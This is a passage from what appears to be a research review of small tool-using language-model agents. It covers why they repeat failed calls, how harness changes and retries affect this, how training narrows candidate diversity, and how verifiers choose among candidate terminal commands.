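| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
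| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 11.67 | 2.24 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

Almost all the greedy repeats come from the three SmolLM2 models, so the 19% is not a typical figure for models of this size.

### Extrapolating to larger models

SmolLM2 is the only family in the experiment with more than one size. Its copying term falls steadily as the models grow, from 21.69 to 11.67 nats, while its meaning term barely changes. The larger models copy less, but they do not make better use of the error message. Across families, size predicts copying poorly. For example, Qwen3-0.6B has a larger copying term than SmolLM2-360M.

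A line fitted to all six models reaches a gain of zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but Gumaan argues against this estimate. The crossing point is more than twenty times the size of the largest model tested, and leaving out one model at a time moves it to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion. The data also can't show whether larger models would reach zero gain by copying less or by using error messages better.

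The split into two terms gives another reason for doubt, because the meaning term is positive on tool calls and the gain would therefore stay negative even if copying disappeared. For the gain to reach zero, larger models would probably have to use error messages better, and the SmolLM2 models show no sign of that.

### Changing the transcript or the decoder

If small agents repeat a failed call mainly because its text is in their context, rewording the error message should not help much. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Cutting the message down to an error category, or adding a hint about the right argument, changed the log-probability of a repeat by less than 0.3 nats. An instruction not to repeat failed calls raised it by 0.07 nats. After the same call had failed twice, the log-probability of another repeat was 3.33 nats higher than after one failure.

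Describing the failure without quoting the call worked much better. For the contact lookup, the history would contain only a note that the first attempt at `find_contact` failed because the tool did not recognise an argument name. The harness can write this note from its own error data without another model call. Across the six models, using such notes removed 76% of the effect. Greedy repeats fell to 2% for SmolLM2-360M and to zero for the others. A note recording only that the attempt had failed worked at least as well on the two models Gumaan tried it on, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the error.

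Another remedy changes the decoder, the software that picks each token, without changing the history. The decoder keeps a list of failed calls and blocks the last token of a listed call once the model has written the rest. Blocking the first token instead would also rule out the correct call, which usually begins the same way.

The simplest remedy is to delete the failed attempt and let the model try again from the earlier history.

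### Fewer repeats without more solved tasks

To test these remedies in practice, Gumaan let Qwen2.5-0.5B choose its own tool calls on 24 ToolShed tasks, with up to six steps per task and greedy decoding. A run counts as ending in a loop if it used all its steps and repeated an action.

| How the harness treats failed calls | Tasks solved, of 24 | Failed actions that repeat an earlier failure | Runs ending in a loop |
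|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes them in full (standard) | 10 | 31% | 29% |
| Quotes them and adds an instruction not to repeat | 14 | 24% | 17% |
| Describes them without quoting | 8 | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes them | 8 | 80% | 67% |
| Quotes them and bans them in the decoder | 10 | 8% | 12% |
| Describes them and bans them in the decoder | 8 | 7% | 4% |

The ban removed about three quarters of the repeats but did not change the number of solved tasks. The instruction led to four more solved tasks, but its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance, and Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the improvement. Gumaan writes in one passage that describing the failure raised success and that the instruction increased repetition, but the paper's results table contradicts both claims. Besides repeating calls, the model wrote ordinary prose instead of the expected tool call in 18% of its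 actions.

In one task, the model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result. It converted the distance correctly, then passed the file-writing tool the expression `str(54.6806)`, which the tool rejected. Under the standard harness, it made the same call five times in a row. With the ban, it kept the faulty expression and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. With both the ban and the description, it attached `.replace` operations to the expression.

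A harness that merges only identical calls would count these as different candidates, although they all keep the same mistake.

Greedy decoding always produces the same action from the same history, so a model must repeat its failure once the record of it is deleted. The 80% repetition rate after deletion is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't count as a repeat. With the failure on record, the rate was 31%, so the standard record reduced repetition of calls that the model had chosen itself.

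The two experiments differ in where the failed calls came from. No model would have written any of the program's broken calls under greedy decoding, so their probability had a lot of room to rise. A call the model has just chosen is already its most likely action. Gumaan did not measure the corrective gain for these calls, which matter most for a working agent.

### Copies of the failed call among eight draws

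If a generator proposes the failed call with probability 0.54, eight independent draws will contain 8 × 0.54 = 4.3 copies of it on average, leaving 3.7 draws for all other calls, including the correct one. The same calculation gives seven copies for SmolLM2-135M and two for Llama-3.2-1B. Merging identical candidates, as Kang and colleagues' harness does, would remove the extra copies without adding any new candidates.

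However, 0.54 is the failed call's share of the probability of four fixed strings, not the rate at which a generator would sample it, since a generator can also write other calls or prose. If the four strings together had half of the total probability, the failed call would appear in 27% of draws, or about two of every eight. Qwen3-0.6B gave the failed call a share of 0.30 but never reproduced it under greedy decoding. Gumaan did not sample any actions at random, so the number of copies of the failed call among sampled candidates is unknown.

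In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) drew eight next actions from the same history, using Qwen3-8B on CodeGym, a set of tasks that take many tool calls to solve. When the history grew past 4,096 tokens, the model summarised the older part. They took 300 such histories and made two versions of each, one with the most recent call and its result and one without. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of draws when the history included it and in 48.8% when it did not.

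In a candidate set of eight, that is about 0.3 copies of the last call with the record and 3.9 without it. The calls had not necessarily failed, and the model is almost five times the size of Gumaan's largest. But the result agrees with Gumaan's deletion experiment, in that a model that can't see its last action is likely to propose it again. If an agent uses best-of-k, a summary that drops the latest step could therefore lead half of the candidates to repeat it.

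Keeping the record of earlier calls prevents most repeats that immediately follow the original call, but not later ones. Chen, Singh and colleagues define a loop as a repeated call that returns the same result as before. Even with its full history, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs. With summaries, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in the history.

Another test used a harness that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result instead. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the block. Its success rate was 25.3% with the block and 25.1% without it. The block kept the agent from executing repeated calls but had almost no effect on what the model proposed.

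### Repetition in small and large models

The clearest comparison of model sizes comes from a much simpler task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models ten buttons with different average rewards and let them choose 50 times. When the models reasoned before each choice, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

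The researchers then wrote histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model mostly copied, choosing the most frequent button 96% of the time whatever its reward, while the largest chose it 14% of the time. The largest model also repeated itself, but mostly because it settled too early on the best button it had found so far.

On CodeGym with summaries, Chen, Singh and colleagues found loops in 57.3% of runs by Qwen3-8B and 38.5% of runs by Qwen3-32B. They then used each model's own loops to train it to prefer the first different, non-looping action that came later in the same run. After this training, Qwen3-8B looped in only 6.1% of runs, so training can evidently reduce repetition more than a fourfold increase in model size does.

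The training results are also a second piece of evidence on whether less repetition means more solved tasks. The success rate barely changed for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 25.1% to 25.9%, but rose from 37.7% to 44.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Perhaps the larger model more often had a useful alternative to the call it was repeating.

*SWE-smith* (2025) reports that more than 25% of coding-agent runs by a 32-billion-parameter open model contained a repetitive sequence of at least ten actions, compared with less than 4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models also differ in developer and training, so the gap can't be attributed to size.

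Other counts show that repetition is common but do not compare sizes:

- **Text games.** *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) followed one model, Jev-1.13.0, which had chosen the right tool in all 200 cases of a single-choice test. It still repeated steps in 44 of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, and 30 of those 44 tasks failed.
- **Web tasks.** In *StressWeb* (2026), 58.4% of runs on unmodified websites contained the same action twice in a row.
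- **Tool use.** *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied question-answering agents built on models such as Gemini-3-Flash. They repeated a call in 30–45% of tasks when they planned one step at a time, but in only 1.9% and 5.9% on the two datasets when they planned the whole sequence in advance.

*Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) examined agents built on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage of text at once instead of writing it token by token. Lower sampling temperatures went with more repetition in 21 of 24 comparisons. In one ALFWorld setting, though, agents using a method that reduced repetition also solved fewer tasks.

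None of these studies separates the effect of model size from the effect of training. They compare released models, which can differ in training even within one family. Separating the two effects would take models of several sizes trained on the same data in the same way.

Evidence also suggests that size alone does not stop a model's earlier mistakes from leading to new ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the history. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors, and this was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem.

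In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning models they tested became less accurate after seeing a failed solution. They asked the models to check the failed solution and then write a new one. On 132 difficult science questions, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS fell from 47.0% correct without the failed solution to 16.9% with it, and the 120-billion-parameter version fell from 58.2% to 35.7%. In the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model lost slightly more accuracy than the 8-billion-parameter one. Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks.

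The two studies may disagree because they involved different kinds of errors. The wrong totals belonged to earlier turns, and the reasoning models did not refer back to them. The failed solutions were attempts at the same problem the model had to solve, which is much closer to an agent's situation when it retries.

### Retries after a failed attempt

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models an agent that retries a whole task while the failed attempt is still in its context. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one with a lower probability p₁. The probability of success within K attempts is then

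1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1).

Yang applied this to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of software repair tasks in one attempt and 81.2% within three. If every attempt had a 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would solve 98.6%. The reported 81.2% implies that p₁, the chance of success on each attempt after a failure, is only 11.3%. Yang attributes the drop from 76.1% to contamination by the failed attempt.

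The figures don't establish this. Yang chose the formula's one free parameter to match one result, so the close fit is not evidence for the model. The prediction of 98.6% also assumes that Verdent is equally likely to succeed on every task. Yang's data include two agents that started each retry afresh, and they fell even further short of the same kind of prediction. One of them, USEagent, solved 49.5% of tasks within five attempts, against a prediction of 86.7%. Yang attributes those gaps to differences in task difficulty, which could also explain the gap for Verdent.

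*The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. It succeeds on 50% of first attempts. But 90% of the tasks it fails are from the harder half, so only 18% of second attempts succeed, even though nothing about the agent has changed.

Huang then used recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 repair tasks. Each run started from the original prompt and a clean workspace, so the agent could not see its earlier failures. It solved 59.7% of tasks with one attempt, 66.1% with two, 68.5% with three and 70.0% with four. On the second attempt, it solved only 16% of the tasks left unsolved by the first, and on the third, it solved 7% of those still unsolved.

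Putting Huang's results for one and three attempts into Yang's formula gives a p₁ of 11.6%, almost the same as the 11.3% for Verdent. Someone using the formula would therefore infer strong contamination where there was none.

Contamination can still be real. Cheng and colleagues compared the same models on the same problems with and without a failed solution, so differences in difficulty can't explain their result. But Yang goes too far in advising that the context be cleared before every retry and describing this as always beneficial. In Gumaan's runs with greedy decoding, deleting the failed step produced more repetition than any other treatment. Random sampling would add some variety, but Qwen3-8B still repeated its last call in almost half of its draws when the record of the failed step was missing.

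## Board-game models that lose alternative moves during training

A model can also propose a narrow set of candidates when its prompt contains no failed call to copy. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, a model trained on board games settled on one move per position even where several were equally good. The prompt gave the rules, the current board and the legal moves, but no earlier moves, so copying cannot explain the result.

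### Positions with several optimal moves

On most agent tasks, it is hard to tell whether a drop in variety is harmful. A model that used to try five commands and now always writes the right one has less variety but performs better. In a small board game, a program can work out every optimal move. If three moves are equally good, a player can vary its choice among them and still be perfectly accurate.

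The study used standard tic-tac-toe and three variants:

- a 15-cell board with 15 winning lines of three
- the 12 corners of two joined cubes, where a player wins by taking all four corners of a rectangle
- a 5×5 board, where a player wins by taking four cells that form a square

A search program solved the first three games exactly. On the 5×5 board it looked four moves ahead and then estimated, so "optimal" is approximate there.

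The model was Qwen3-8B. For each game, the researchers chose 200 positions, half of them from the training data, and left out positions where every legal move was optimal. The model picked a move eight times in each position. Its accuracy is the share of picks that were optimal, and its variety is the entropy of the picks:

H = −Σ_a p_a log₂ p_a,

where p_a is the share of picks that went to move a. Entropy is 0 bits if all eight picks are the same, 1 bit if they split evenly between two moves, and 3 bits if all eight differ.

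A player that improves has to give up some entropy, because it stops making bad moves. The researchers calculated how much. If a position has n legal moves, m of them optimal, and the player picks an optimal one with probability p, its entropy can be at most

h(p) + p log₂ m + (1 − p) log₂(n − m).

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether the pick is optimal. The other two terms are the uncertainty about which move the player picks within the optimal and non-optimal groups. They are greatest when the player spreads its picks evenly within each group.

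In a position with six legal moves, three of them optimal, a player that chooses uniformly at random has an accuracy of 50% and an entropy of 2.58 bits. A perfect player can still have an entropy of 1.58 bits if it chooses evenly among the optimal moves, so perfect play requires losing only one bit. A player that always makes the same optimal move loses the other 1.58 bits without becoming more accurate.

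### Fine-tuning on one move per position

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The plain version of the training data paired each position with one optimal move, the first on the solver's list. Training on this data made Qwen3-8B more accurate, but its entropy fell well below the ceiling for that accuracy. Most of the drop happened in the first few passes through the data, before the model had become very accurate.

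The training data partly explain the low entropy, because they always show the same move for the same position and a perfect imitator would therefore have zero entropy. But the model also narrowed its choices in positions it had not trained on. Estimating entropy from only eight picks also gives a somewhat low result. A player choosing evenly among three moves would score 1.38 bits on average instead of 1.58. That error is too small to account for the near-zero entropy of some of the trained models.

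Reasoning before each move narrowed the model's choices further. The researchers compared answers with and without reasoning for three versions of the model, on four games and on both old and new positions. Reasoning lowered entropy in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and in the other three the model was almost deterministic either way. Accuracy rose substantially only in standard tic-tac-toe. The researchers suggest that the model starts with a weak preference and strengthens it by repeatedly justifying it, but they did not test this.

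Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the original model but by only 0.09 for the fine-tuned one. A better prompt can also make play less varied, without any training. An automatic prompt optimiser made the original model somewhat stronger, but reduced the number of different games it played against a simple scripted opponent from 96 out of 200 to 6 out of 200.

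The researchers also built a second dataset that showed every optimal move. Both datasets had the same positions and the same number of rows. For a position with three optimal moves, the first dataset repeated one move three times, and the second showed each move once. Training on all the optimal moves preserved much more entropy at similar accuracy, but only when the model also reasoned. Its reasoning examples assessed every legal move before listing the optimal ones. Without reasoning, the model trained on all optimal moves was often less accurate.

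### Self-training with an imperfect verifier

A model can also lose variety when it trains on its own answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers and train on those it accepted. Over the rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, meaning the model solved more problems on the first try but fewer when given many tries.

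The same loss occurred when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the attempts, but not when they were selected using the true answers. *Mind the Gap* attributes the difference to wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Each round makes these answers more common, and on some questions they eventually crowd out the rare correct ones. An agent could have the same problem if its developers retrained the generator on actions picked by an imperfect verifier.

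### How reinforcement learning drops a correct route

True answers do not always prevent the loss, however. Reinforcement learning for mathematics normally uses them, and it can still narrow a model. In GRPO, a widely used method, each update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation.
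4. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse a simplified version of this process and identify two biases. Selection bias arises because training can reward a correct solution only if the model samples it, and the model samples likely solutions more often. Reinforcement bias means that a solution gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had.

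Suppose a model solves a question by route A with probability 0.30 and by route B with probability 0.02, and is otherwise wrong. In eight draws, A appears at least once 94% of the time and B only 15% of the time. If A appears but B does not, and the update triples the weight of rewarded routes before rescaling, A rises to 56% and B falls to 1.25%. The model's success rate rises from 32% to 57.5%, but B is less likely to appear in the next eight draws.

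If both routes appear, A rises to 55% and B to 3.7%, so A is still 15 times as likely as B. Gai and colleagues say that reinforcement bias sharpens the distribution further, but in this simplified model it leaves the proportions among correct routes unchanged, and the narrowing comes from routes the model fails to sample.

This probably also explains why self-training with true answers did no damage. *Mind the Gap* drew 128 answers per question, and a route with a 2% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 128 only 7.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning uses much smaller groups over hundreds of updates, so a rare route has many more chances to be missed. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) similarly links the loss to continued training on problems the model has already learned.

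### Questions that the model never solved

Losing route B is harmless on the example question, where route A works, unless the model also stops trying B on other questions where A fails. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that this kind of loss spreads from one question to others.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics questions and recorded every answer the models wrote during training. They then sampled the same number of answers to the same questions from the original models. The models in training solved questions faster at first, but they eventually fell behind and solved fewer in total than the original models.

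This is surprising because of step 3. When every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so the question has no effect on the update. Yet the trained model produced fewer different answers to its unsolved questions than the original model did. All questions share the same parameters, so what the model learned on solved questions changed its answers to the unsolved ones. Without that effect, it would have answered the unsolved questions exactly as the original did and could never have fallen behind.

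In groups of eight answers, the trained model gave an average of 4.8 different answers to unsolved questions and 2.3 to solved ones. Adding a penalty for repeating an answer within the group raised the average for unsolved questions to 5.4 and left the average for solved questions at 2.3. If agents behave the same way, training on easy steps could remove alternatives at hard steps, where having alternatives for the verifier to check matters most.

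### When pass@1 rises and pass@k falls

In one comparison by Gai and colleagues, GRPO raised pass@1 by 9.5 points over the original model. The trained model's lead fell to 7.5 points with 16 draws and 0.7 with 2,048, and it trailed by 3.8 points with 8,192. An agent that draws eight candidates would still do better with the trained model, since the loss appears only after thousands of draws.

Models can also lose alternatives much sooner. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, as it can list every optimal move in the small board games. The table compares a 3-billion-parameter model early and late in GRPO training.

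| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 12.1% | 42.9% |
| pass@64 | 63.3% | 57.0% |
| pass@256 | 75.0% | 62.1% |
| Share of all valid solutions found in 320 draws | 46.7% | 26.8% |

To see how the model lost these solutions, Zhou and Li grouped the solutions from a second training run by their first number and operation. They found 28 groups that an early version of the model had used but a later version never used in 320 draws. When they supplied the first number and operation, the later version reached a valid solution of the intended kind 53% of the time, about as often as the early version. The later version could still finish these solutions but no longer started them on its own, so a verifier would never receive them.

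Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Zhou and Li also tested OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers used supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, and then reinforcement learning. Between the first stage and the last, its average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, while the variety of its first calculations barely changed.

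Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of variety, because one correct candidate is enough to count a problem as solved. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that a model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in wording after GRPO than after another training method, although the pass@8 and pass@32 scores were indistinguishable.

### Training on several correct solutions

Zhou and Li also fine-tuned the same 3-billion-parameter model on worked Countdown solutions, varying how many solutions they showed for each puzzle.

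| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, late version | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 1 solution per puzzle | 12.0% | 85.6% | 47.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 2 solutions | 22.1% | 89.3% | 55.1% |
| Fine-tuning, 4 solutions | 33.3% | 91.6% | 70.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 8 solutions | 29.3% | 90.3% | 76.6% |

As in the board games, showing the model more of the correct options preserved more variety. The GRPO model still had the best pass@1, so it is the better choice for an agent that draws one candidate, while a fine-tuned model is better for an agent with many draws and a good verifier. The variety may not survive further training, though. When Zhou and Li used GRPO to further train the version trained on four solutions, its outputs became concentrated again.

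Even with one example per puzzle, the fine-tuned models found more of the solutions than the GRPO model, but in the board games, training on one move per position was enough to narrow play. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) likewise found that fine-tuning a base model increased the number of different correct solutions it wrote, while reinforcement learning reduced it. Fine-tuning can evidently widen a model's choices when the examples contain approaches it rarely used, and narrow them when the examples repeat one of several options it already had.

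Those examples can also come from the model itself rather than a solver. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) had a model write several solutions to each problem, asking each time for one that differed from the earlier ones, and then trained the model on all of them. Coverage rose even though the solutions were not checked for correctness. Training on solutions that the model had written independently of one another changed coverage at 100 or more draws by only 0.7, 1.8 and −3.4 points.

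Another option is to change the reward. Gai and colleagues gave extra reward to correct answers that the model considered unlikely, and the resulting model still beat the original by 1.6 points even at 8,192 draws. They also tested a cruder bonus that encouraged variety in all answers, right or wrong. It improved pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown puzzles, which averaged 15.7 valid solutions, but lowered it by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5. Extra variety is therefore most useful when a problem has many correct answers.

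### Model size and training

If "weaker" means less trained, a weaker model may well propose more varied candidates. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was more accurate but had a narrower range of moves, although its number of parameters had not changed. Zhou and Li compared the effects of size and training directly, using Qwen2.5 models of two sizes before and after reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with the entropy of the first calculation in nats.

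| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 37.9% | 75.4% | 1.06 |
| 7B, trained | 51.0% | 76.0% | 0.74 |
| 14B, original | 37.7% | 77.4% | 1.21 |
| 14B, trained | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.71 |

Training lowered entropy by 0.32 nats in the smaller model and 0.50 in the larger one. The larger model, which is twice the size, had 0.14 nats more entropy before training but almost the same entropy afterwards, so small size alone does not explain the low variety. Lower entropy did not reduce coverage here, since pass@64 stayed the same or rose slightly.

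### Agents that use tools

The studies so far involve board games, puzzles and mathematics questions that a model answers in a single reply. Two experiments with tool-using agents had different results.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a search tool and 100 questions that required two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With up to 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 questions. After fine-tuning on example searches it solved 73, and after reinforcement learning on the same training problems it solved 81. The reinforcement-learning model solved five questions that the original did not and missed one that the original solved, a difference that could be chance. Its lead over the fine-tuned model is less likely to be chance, since it solved nine questions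 that the fine-tuned model did not and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found higher coverage after reinforcement learning. With eight attempts, a 4-billion-parameter agent went from 48.3% to 59.0% on programming tasks and from 33.5% to 46.0% on database queries. But with only a quarter of the usual turns, the programming result fell from 34.0% to 29.2%.

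To find out why, the researchers put the original and trained models in the same situations and drew 16 next actions from each. The trained model's actions were better on average in only 46.8% of situations on the programming tasks and 42.8% in a grid-navigation game. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, the figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained agent solves more tasks largely because it recovers better from mistakes, which helps an agent that selects among complete attempts. A step-level verifier would usually receive candidates that are better on average only after an error.

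An average over 16 actions doesn't show how good the best one is or how many differ in effect. It is therefore still unknown whether training narrows the set of next actions a tool-using agent proposes, and whether it removes useful ones. To measure this as the board-game study did, researchers would need tool tasks for which a program can list every useful next action.

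## Terminal agents of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters choosing among eight commands

Researchers can test coverage on terminal tasks without a list of every useful command by letting a much stronger model choose among a small agent's candidate commands. If the agent then solves many more tasks, its candidate sets must have contained useful commands that its usual verifier missed. When Kang and colleagues ran this test on an agent with 9 billion parameters, its success rate rose from 50% to 68%.

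The three main generators, TMAX-4B, TMAX-9B and TMAX-27B, specialise in terminal work. TMAX-9B is Qwen3.5-9B trained further by reinforcement learning on synthetic terminal tasks. Most of the experiments use TerminalBench-Lite, whose tasks range from software engineering to security and scientific computing. Each agent attempted 98 tasks three times, for a total of 294 runs of at most 64 steps each.

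### From eight commands to one

The generator samples eight commands at temperature 0.8, producing new reasoning before each one. The harness then drops malformed commands and merges identical ones, and the verifier compares those that remain.

Merging saves verifier calls but discards how often the generator wrote each command. Suppose six of the eight draws are command A, one is B and one is C. A random pick from the eight draws would run A three quarters of the time. After merging, a verifier that chooses at random would run A only a third of the time. Removing the most frequent command's advantage helps when that command is wrong, but it also makes a poor verifier more likely to reject that command when it is right.

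Kang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among the commands. In listwise verification, the verifier receives all of them in one call and returns the letter of the best. In pointwise verification, it scores each command from 0 to 10 in a separate call, and the highest score wins. In pairwise verification, it receives two commands at a time, scores both from 1 to 10 and picks a winner.

Comparing every pair among eight commands would take 28 calls, so the harness runs a shorter tournament. It first arranges the commands in a ring and compares each with its two neighbours, which takes eight calls. It then runs all the remaining comparisons that involve any of the four commands with the best results, for a total of 22 to 25 calls.

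Clear wins count for more than narrow ones. The weight of a comparison is the difference between the two scores divided by 9, with a minimum of 0.1. If a command wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6, the comparisons have weights of 0.67 and 0.11. The command's final score is then 0.67/0.78, or 86%, although it won only half of its comparisons.

With TMAX-9B as the verifier, pairwise verification produced about 125,700 output tokens per run, compared with 7,000 for pointwise and 600 for listwise verification.

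### The same generator with different verifiers

In every row of this table, TMAX-9B wrote the commands. Except in the first row, it drew eight at each step.

| How the agent chooses its command | Successful runs | Tasks solved in at least one of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Draws only one command | 50.00% | 69.39% |
| Takes the first command that parses | 49.66% | 66.33% |
| TMAX-9B, listwise | 51.02% | 67.35% |
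| TMAX-9B, pointwise | 52.38% | 67.35% |
| TMAX-9B, pairwise | 54.76% | 71.43% |
| Distilled TMAX-9B, pairwise | 57.14% | 75.51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, listwise | 68.03% | 80.61% |

The second row is the control, which has no verifier but skips commands that do not parse. Skipping them does not help this agent, so the gains further down the table come from ranking.

The distilled verifier is TMAX-9B fine-tuned on about 117,000 pairwise judgments by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. The weights added in this training were active only during verification, so the generator stayed the same.

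The last row is evidence against candidates being a small agent's main limit. GPT-5.6 Sol could only choose among commands written by TMAX-9B, yet 200 of the 294 runs succeeded, compared with 147 for the ordinary agent. More than a third of the ordinary agent's failures were therefore avoidable using commands that the 9-billion-parameter model could already write. With the listwise format and eight draws held fixed, replacing TMAX-9B with GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier raised the success rate by 17 points. The resulting success rate is close to the 71.09% that TMAX-27B, a model three times the size, reaches when it draws one command per step.

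GPT-5.6 Sol may have missed useful commands, so an oracle might do better than 68%. The experiment does not show why the other 94 runs failed. If better selection could not have prevented any of those failures, missing candidates would account for most of the original failures (94 of 147). The verifier therefore accounts for at least 36% of the original failures, and the experiment sets no upper limit on its share.

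The strong verifier can also steer a run through a sequence of commands that the agent would almost never produce on its own. The ordinary agent takes about 21 steps on a typical task. If each of 20 steps offered eight different commands, the verifier would be choosing among 8^20 sequences, or about a billion billion. TMAX-9B could write the necessary commands, but it may not have been able to plan the sequence itself.

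The benefit of drawing more commands depended on the verifier. Drawing eight commands instead of four raised the success rate by 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol as the verifier. When TMAX-9B was the verifier and gave reasons for its judgments, the change was between −0.3 and 1.7 points across the formats, with or without distillation. When it compared pairs and answered only A or B, the gain was 3.4 points before distillation and 4.8 after. Some of these differences could be due to chance.

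The smaller gains in the table are less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is −0.7 to 10.2 points with pairwise self-verification and 1.4 to 12.9 points with the distilled verifier. Kang and colleagues give no interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its gain of 18 points is about three times the margin of error in those two comparisons.

### Where the weaker verifiers go wrong

The researchers also compared the verifiers' judgments on saved commands from 21 tasks kept out of the distillation data. Before distillation, TMAX-9B agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 59% of pairs and ranked the same command first at 39% of steps. After distillation, these figures rose to 75% and 58%. Agreement on the best command fell from 68% in the first four steps of a run to 54% in steps 17 to 32. All of these figures measure agreement with a stronger model, which can itself be wrong.

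Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed the disagreements and categorized those it considered clear mistakes by the weaker verifier. After distillation, 67% of the mistakes were about what a command would do or whether it could run.

In one of them, the agent had to recover a six-character code, and a scan suggested that it began with "WaNa". One candidate searched for codes beginning with W and generated the last letters with the C expression `'a' + s1`. The distilled verifier marked this expression as an error and gave `s1 + 'a'` as the correct form, although the two are equal. It ranked this candidate below one that tried the prefixes "BASE" and "base". The verifier also gave a higher score to the command that would probably have killed its own process while looking for "9090" than to one that avoided this problem.

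TMAX-27B made a different kind of mistake when judging its own commands. The task was to write a program that replaced each group of equivalent names with the alphabetically first one. Under that rule, build, compile and link should all become "build", but a worked example in the same prompt used "compile". The agent's program already produced "build". Two of the eight commands would have investigated the conflict, and another would have rewritten the program to match the example. The verifier chose the rewrite, and the program then failed one of the 12 hidden tests.

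The verifier's prompt may have contributed to this choice. It included an instruction to prefer commands that change the state over those that only produce more observations, and the model's criticism of one of the diagnostic commands used almost the same words. A better prompt might have led to a different choice from the same eight commands.

More computation did not reliably correct such mistakes. When the distilled verifier judged every pair five times, its output grew fivefold, but the success rate fell from 57.14% to 53.40%. When it answered only A or B, without written reasoning, the success rate rose to 59.18% for TMAX-9B but fell for the other two sizes.

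### Each size judging its own commands

Kang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with TMAX-4B and TMAX-27B. In the second row of the table, each model chooses among its own eight commands by pairwise verification.

| | TMAX-4B | TMAX-9B | TMAX-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One command per step | 38.78% | 50.00% | 71.09% |
| Self-verification | 41.50% | 54.76% | 73.13% |
| Gain from self-verification, 95% interval in points | −3.1 to 8.8 | −0.7 to 10.2 | −3.7 to 7.5 |
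| Distilled verifier | 43.88% | 57.14% | 76.19% |
| Self-verification among three complete runs | 34.69% | 55.10% | 73.47% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three ordinary runs | 57.14% | 69.39% | 82.65% |

Self-verification adds 2.7 points for TMAX-4B, 4.8 for TMAX-9B and 2.0 for TMAX-27B, and all three intervals include zero. Even if these gains were exact, they would not show whether smaller models propose worse candidates, because each model also judges its own candidates. TMAX-4B might gain less than TMAX-9B because its candidate sets contain fewer useful commands, or because it is worse at recognising them. TMAX-27B has fewer failures left to correct, so its small gain is also hard to interpret.

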